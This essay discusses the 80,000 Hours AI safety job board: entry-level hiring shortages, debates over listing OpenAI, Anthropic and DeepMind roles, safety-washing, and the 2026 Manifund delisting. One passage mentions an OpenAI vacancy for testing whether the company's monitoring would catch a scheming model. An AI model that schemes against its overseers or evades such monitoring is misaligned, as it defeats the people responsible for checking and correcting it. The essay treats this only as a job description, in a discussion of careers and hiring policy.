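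Personal contacts seem to matter most for generalists, such as people who run operations or organise programmes. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that most fellowships select for research skills, so connections are the most promising way for generalists to get a first job. Finance and legal staff are an exception, since employers can usually hire them from outside the field.

*Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* is more encouraging. It argues that a network helps a bit but can't make up for weak skills, and that most AI safety organisations choose candidates fairly and well. It advises applicants to do the kind of work they want to get hired for and put it online. This disagrees with MATS less than it seems to, because a researcher can publish code for a stranger to judge, but an operations manager would find it much harder to show a stranger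 that an office ran smoothly.

Juniors should in theory gain the most from a public board, since employers advertise a larger share of junior jobs, but there are few such jobs. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) looked at 69 roles that eight AI safety organisations, excluding frontier companies, were advertising on 17 June 2026. Only 6% (about four jobs) were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. Eight employers on one day is a small sample, but the result helps explain why so many newcomers apply for fellowships.

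### Why employers reject good applicants

In *80,000 Hours says we need more people* (February 2026), Nick asked how a field could be short of people when every new role on the board seemed to attract hundreds of applicants with excellent credentials. Barnes replied that applicants often lack the right skills and background knowledge, and that organisations struggle to absorb more staff.

Nick was not satisfied. He argued that any employer with 300 good applicants will pick the one who needs the least training, and he saw that as a sign of a market with plenty of people in it. When technology companies were desperate for staff during the pandemic, they hired quickly and trained people who were not a perfect fit. He also asked why, if the real shortage is of managers, more money isn't going into training them. Another commenter compared 80,000 Hours to a restaurant that truthfully advertises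 its tacos all over the city but runs out after 50 customers, so the people who drove across town won't come back.

I think Barnes is right about the cause. A shortage of experienced supervisors would produce both the vacancies and the rejections, and the MATS interviews found such a shortage. But I also think his critics are right that "we need more people" is a poor way to describe the problem to a graduate who has just been rejected for the fortieth time.

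Employers may also be making the shortage worse. One hiring manager interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* regularly found at least 20 candidates per round who looked ready for the next stage. Five interviewees on the hiring side described screening questions that tested familiarity with the community more than professional competence, such as which events a candidate had attended. Career changers in the study described employers who took months over a hiring round or preferred leaving a role unfilled to hiring the wrong person. Most of these career changers came forward after an earlier article on the same problem, so they may be unusually frustrated.

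One more strong candidate from the board changes little for a role that already has 20. The board can do more for an employer that has searched for months without success, provided it reaches someone the employer will trust without a mutual acquaintance.

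## Should the board advertise jobs at frontier AI companies?

80,000 Hours advertises jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind even though it fears that the technology these companies are building could cause a catastrophe. People in the AI safety community have complained about this since at least 2023. In response to their complaints and to bad news about OpenAI, 80,000 Hours has changed which of these jobs it lists and what it tells applicants about the employers.

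### What the board will and won't list

80,000 Hours argues in its FAQ that a job's effect on the world can be very different from the employer's overall effect. Someone might do good at a harmful company because the work itself is valuable, because they could make the company less harmful, or because they would gain skills to use somewhere better. Large companies and governments are also the most important players in several of the problems 80,000 Hours cares about, so it thinks people who want to help shouldn't ignore them.

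80,000 Hours also writes in the FAQ that it almost never makes sense to pursue a greater good by taking a job that directly causes a lot of harm. It advises people to take a harmless job at a harmful employer only if the job is significantly better than their other options, because working there could corrupt their values or signal support for the harmful work. If the choice is close, 80,000 Hours prefers the better employer.

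Barnes added to these limits in a 2025 forum discussion. A commenter had argued that someone who finds prisons deplorable shouldn't recruit prison guards by presenting the work positively, even if a kinder guard would do less harm. Barnes replied that the board would not list a role it thought net harmful in the hope that its reader would do less damage than another hire. He called that "too morally fraught to propose to a stranger". He also would not list a job that a person would have to do badly to do good. He might list a role in which the average hire would make the world worse but a user of the board would make it better, though he couldn't immediately think of one.

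Suppose, using invented numbers, that the average hire would do 3 units of harm in some job and a user of the board would do only 1. Hiring the user would prevent 2 units of harm, but Barnes would still refuse to list the job. He might list it if the user would do 1 unit of good.

### Remmelt's complaint

Remmelt Ellen, an AI safety organiser, emailed 80,000 Hours in May 2023 about its listings at OpenAI and Anthropic. Several of the jobs had no obvious connection with safety. One OpenAI job was for an IT engineer to support the company's Macs and audiovisual equipment. Anthropic was hiring a product manager to prototype products, and a "Prompt Engineer and Librarian" to document good ways of using its models for customers.

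Remmelt also objected to the job cards. Anthropic's card described it as a safety company, and neither its card nor OpenAI's mentioned that safety researchers had left OpenAI or that the two companies were competing to build more powerful systems. He guessed that more than half of the board's users knew little of this.

80,000 Hours removed one job, for a software engineer on OpenAI's "human data" team, because it looked more focused on capabilities than the advertisement first entered in its system had suggested. It defended the other jobs by pointing to its articles, and the correspondence gradually stopped.

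In February 2024, Remmelt argued publicly, in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, that even safety researchers do harm at frontier AI companies. He thinks they can't keep up with the engineers who make the models more complex and connected, and that their methods for inspecting and aligning models also help the companies sell them. Benjamin Hilton, who had written 80,000 Hours' article on working at AI labs, disagreed. He replied that a job at a lab could be the best step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles", and that this was the core reason for listing such jobs. His article had recommended the labs as places to learn quickly and meet impressive people.

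Barnes then restored the links from the cards for leading AI companies to Hilton's article. Staff had accidentally deleted those links a few weeks earlier while editing the Airtable. The cards had linked to the article since its publication in June 2023. Barnes also removed the prompt engineer and librarian role because he had concluded that it didn't meet the bar.

Staff had let both of the removed jobs through their usual quick check, and took them down only after an outsider complained.

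### The call to delist OpenAI

By the summer of 2024 the argument was about OpenAI's conduct. Raymond Arnold, writing as Raemon (2024), in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, gave four main reasons for removing it:

- OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. By his account it supplied nowhere near that much, then disbanded the team when Jan Leike, one of its leaders, left.
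- It had widely used non-disparagement agreements, which barred people from criticising the company and often from revealing that they had signed.
- Helen Toner, a former board member, had said that the chief executive, Sam Altman, misled the board.
- Several former employees had said that OpenAI's safety culture was not on track to handle AGI.

Raemon accepted that some people might do good at OpenAI. But they would need to know the company well and keep their own judgement under pressure, and he didn't think a public job board would select for such people. He didn't object to 80,000 Hours publishing articles that weighed the pros and cons. He also wanted Anthropic removed, though he thought that case was less clear.

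Barnes replied that he agreed OpenAI had been manipulative, and that he had lost confidence it would prioritise existential safety. Since the previous month's news stories, he had listed only its information security and direct safety roles, a small percentage of the jobs OpenAI advertised. He defended listing the security roles by arguing that even a reckless company wants to stop competitors from stealing its models, and that the world is better off if it succeeds. He thought the safety roles were worth filling even if the people in them had little political power and their work came second to capabilities.

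Barnes described the roles he had dropped as "more tangentially safety-related". Remmelt objected that this played down the old policy, and he was right. Hilton had openly defended non-safety roles five months earlier, and it is hard to see IT support as safety work.

Barnes also rewrote OpenAI's job card twice during the discussion.

| Date | What OpenAI's card told applicants |
|---|---|
| Before 5 July 2024 | OpenAI is a "leading" AI company with teams working on alignment, policy and security. It is in the news over its safety work. An article covers "considerations" about working there. |
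| 5 July 2024 | 80,000 Hours recommends specific positions that may be high impact, and does not necessarily recommend others. |
| 8 August 2024 | OpenAI is a "frontier" company. 80,000 Hours "posts" specific opportunities there. The article covers "concerns about doing harm", and there are also concerns about OpenAI's HR practices. |

The August version uses several phrases from a draft Raemon had offered, but leaves out his advice that applicants judge for themselves whether a role is net positive. Barnes changed "considerations" to "concerns about doing harm" on the cards for Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well.

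The safety researcher Neel Nanda welcomed the update but thought the HR note linked to the wrong story. The linked story was about clauses that stopped staff from talking to regulators, whereas he would first warn a friend that OpenAI had been willing to threaten to take back stock it had already paid people. Barnes had kept the note short so that people would read it, but a commenter who looked for the disclaimer on 24 July couldn't find it.

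### The 2025 policy and the current listings

In 2025 the psychologist Geoffrey Miller complained that he had seen the board advertise dozens of jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and similar companies, including jobs in capabilities, lobbying and propaganda. Barnes asked which roles Miller meant. He said the board's policy was to post no capabilities roles at frontier companies and to aim for jobs that could make a real contribution to safety.

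Miller's reply didn't name any. He argued that nobody had shown that people could keep a superintelligent system aligned with human values over the long term. If they can't, all safety research at these companies only creates a false sense of security. But this argument would apply equally to technical research at the nonprofits on the board, so it does little to settle which employers the board should list.

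The 2025 policy is much stricter than Hilton's position from the year before. It is less clear about jobs in communications, government relations or operations, which neither build more powerful models nor make them safer. Staff could count some of these as contributions to safety, depending on how generously they read the advertisement. In the article, Hilton also called the line between capabilities and safety research extremely fuzzy, and admitted that people had a fairly poor record of predicting which research would help with safety.

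Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together still account for about a tenth of the board's roles. Even under the stricter policy, Anthropic has 39 roles listed, slightly more than the 33 that Remmelt counted in July 2024.

Some of OpenAI's recent vacancies also appear on the EA Opportunities Board. One is for researchers to help OpenAI's Preparedness team prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Another involves testing whether OpenAI's monitoring would catch a scheming model, and adding whatever works to the company's safety processes. Judging by their descriptions, both would meet Barnes's policy. The EA Opportunities Board labels them "Direct high impact on an important cause". People who find the jobs there won't see any warning 80,000 Hours puts on its own listings unless the EA Opportunities Board copies it.

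### If the company will hire someone anyway

The simplest argument for listing the jobs came from a commenter called JackM, who said that OpenAI will fill its vacancies whatever 80,000 Hours does, so removing them from the board only makes it more likely that the person hired won't care about safety.

Raemon replied that caring isn't enough. Two groups of safety researchers had already left OpenAI, and some had said publicly that they had lost confidence in it. He thought only about one in 200 people in effective altruism could resist the social pressure well enough to make joining worth discussing, and those people would hear about jobs through their contacts. He also pointed out that a company hires the candidate it thinks is best. If OpenAI tends to steer good people into capabilities work, he argued, hiring a slightly better candidate would do slightly more harm. He expected the overall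 effect of one more person joining to be harmful but close to zero.

In the earlier discussion with Remmelt, another commenter said that even a powerless safety researcher could learn what is happening inside the company, talk to capabilities researchers over lunch, leave a written record of their concerns and, if necessary, blow the whistle. Remmelt said whistleblowing was the crux for him, because if nobody did it, he saw little reason for safety researchers to be there.

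The departures from OpenAI support both sides. They suggest that safety staff struggled to change the company. But Raemon's own case relied on public statements by Leike and another former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, who could speak with authority because they had worked there. The non-disparagement agreements weaken this benefit of working there, since someone who has signed one may be unable to tell anyone what they learned.

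On its own, JackM's argument would also justify advertising capabilities roles, because OpenAI will fill those too. Barnes doesn't advertise them, so his position also depends on the claim that the safety work is good in itself.

### Who needs a job board to find OpenAI?

A commenter called Elizabeth asked what listing OpenAI's safety jobs achieves, separately from what the jobs themselves achieve. OpenAI is the most publicised AI company in the world, and she thought that anyone who learned of these jobs only through 80,000 Hours was unlikely to be good at them. She thought the listings would mainly influence people who already knew about OpenAI and were hesitating, by making the jobs look approved.

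Jeff Kaufman, who defended the board on other points, largely conceded this one. He saw little value or harm in listing OpenAI's safety positions, and wasn't convinced that seeing them on the board would change anyone's plans for the better.

Elizabeth made an exception for information security, because a good security engineer might never have thought of applying to OpenAI. Raemon weakly disagreed with listing security jobs but accepted it as a reasonable position. Security jobs are the easiest listings to defend, both for Elizabeth's reason and because the work is useful even if OpenAI's leaders are as bad as their critics think.

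The case for listing safety research jobs is weaker. A listing might still help someone who knows of OpenAI but hasn't noticed a particular team or vacancy, and it saves people from checking dozens of careers pages. These benefits are modest and have to be weighed against the risk of misleading someone about the employer.

Elizabeth also objected that no job board should host a company that withholds pay its staff have already earned. Kaufman replied that an employer can treat people badly and still offer important work, as with some government jobs that pay very little, or graduate programs, where supervisors often have great power over their students. Elizabeth answered that applicants can see a low salary in the advertisement, whereas OpenAI had misled people about the terms of the job. That is a good reason to add a prominent warning, but less obviously a reason to remove the job, since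 people who have read the warning can decide for themselves.

### Does a listing count as approval?

Barnes says the board doesn't endorse organisations. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher in the effective altruism community, thought many readers would assume that it does, because 80,000 Hours is known for helping people do good and does approve of many employers on the board. He proposed splitting the board into one section with only roles at organisations that 80,000 Hours was happy to stand behind and another with any role that might do good. Kaufman suggested a similar split, with the second group hidden until the user clicks to see more, but only if many users turned out to be newcomers who ignore disclaimers.

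Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wanted blunter warnings. He compared 80,000 Hours to a credit rating agency, which is useless if it can't give a bad rating. Many people had trusted what the effective altruism community said about FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, and had suffered for it. In his draft card for OpenAI, he compared working there to joining a large tobacco company in order to reduce the harm it does, and advised against any role outside safety and computer security.

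Cotton-Barratt agreed with much of this but worried that if 80,000 Hours publicly told people to treat a company as hostile, the company might become suspicious of anyone who came from the board. Habryka would have accepted that risk, and thought that softening the warning meant giving in to a threat. Cotton-Barratt produced a milder draft, which kept the tobacco comparison but added that thoughtful people disagree about whether to slow AI down. Habryka disagreed with it but called it defensible. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, noticed that the paragraph would apply equally well to Anthropic, and Cotton-Barratt said he would also keep the details about OpenAI's conduct.

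80,000 Hours could measure how many users misunderstand the board. Cotton-Barratt said he would change his mind if a survey found that fewer than 10% of users thought the board was more or less endorsing the employers. The Twitter poll was about a different question, career capital, but its results suggest that even people who know effective altruism well could misread the board this way.

Cotton-Barratt's two sections would probably work better than another rewrite of the cards, because users would see the distinction without reading the small print. But staff would have to judge every employer, including small ones they barely know. A simpler version would be to visibly label roles at the few companies 80,000 Hours already warns about.

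### Telling safety work from safety-washing

Safety-washing means labelling work as safety mainly for appearances. Raemon asked how Barnes would notice if OpenAI did this, and used a live advertisement for an alignment researcher as an example. The job included writing machine learning code, running experiments and building interfaces for people to interact with the models. He thought there was about a 60% chance that it was really capabilities work.

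Barnes judged OpenAI roles by the team they were on. OpenAI described one team's purpose as making AI systems follow human intentions even when people can no longer supervise them directly, and given that purpose, the duties seemed fine to him. He was also happy to list roles on the Preparedness team, which tracks catastrophic risks. He was more cautious about Safety Systems, where safety work could blend into product work, and he had declined to list some other safety-related roles at OpenAI.

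He said he would turn against a team if it published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if OpenAI changed its stated goal to be less about safety. He declined to put a probability on the risk of safety-washing, but said he didn't expect the team descriptions to be "straightforward lies".

Raemon thought this relied too much on OpenAI's word. He also argued that, even if the company was honest, a team could work on present-day models in the mistaken belief that the lessons would carry over to superintelligence. To outsiders, its work would look much like that of a team that was right, or one that the company kept for publicity.

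The Superalignment team is a good test of Barnes's method. Its stated purpose was real, and people who cared about the problem worked there. If Raemon's account of the team's computing power is correct, the description would still have badly misled applicants about what the team could do. Barnes acknowledged that teams might lack resources, but neither of his tests would detect this before people took the jobs. Waiting a year for publications is slow when a team may not last much longer than that.

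80,000 Hours could learn more from people who recently left these companies. It could ask two or three former members of each team whether they had the computing power and freedom to do the advertised work, which job descriptions don't reveal. Non-disparagement agreements would prevent some from answering, and if a company still enforces them, applicants have a reason to be cautious.

### The Manifund removal

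In September 2026, Barnes removed every opportunity at Manifund, a charity that runs a funding platform. Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, the former head of Alameda Research, a trading firm at the centre of the FTX fraud. *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026) announced the hire on 11 September and disclosed that she had been working there for two months under the pseudonym "Carol". Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, wrote that she had admitted her faults and served her time in prison, and that he believed in redemption.

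Toon (2026) reports in *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems* that the Centre for Effective Altruism said it would stop giving Manifund a platform, for example at recruiting booths. Chen said publicly that Manifund might not survive.

Barnes wrote in a forum comment that "on reading the news", almost certainly of the hire, he had taken down Manifund's opportunities without announcing it. He disclosed this to correct the impression that a silent majority in effective altruism still considered Manifund usable. He suspected that most organisations in effective altruism were also "opposed to future collaboration" but not saying so.

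This is hard to reconcile with judging roles rather than organisations. He didn't say that any particular job at Manifund had become less useful. Opposition to collaborating with an organisation is also very close to the stance Raemon asked him to take towards OpenAI in 2024. Barnes agreed then that the company had behaved badly, but kept some of its jobs on the board.

There are reasons to treat the two differently. Every job at a small charity depends on the organisation's reputation and survival, whereas a security engineer at OpenAI can protect its models whatever the chief executive has done. OpenAI will also influence how AI turns out whether or not 80,000 Hours approves of the company, and other funders could more easily take over Manifund's work. But these are judgements about employers, and the board evidently has some standard for an organisation's conduct, which Barnes seems to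 apply more or less strictly depending on the employer's importance.

As a result, the board is toughest on the employers with the least power. Raemon conceded that OpenAI probably wouldn't care about being delisted, while a small charity that recruits from the effective altruism community has much more to lose.

Barnes's silence also made the FAQ misleading. It tells users to treat the absence of a role as a neutral signal, but these roles were missing because he had decided against the employer. If the board published a short list of organisations whose roles it has stopped posting, with a sentence explaining each decision, users could take those decisions into account and the organisations would have a chance to reply.
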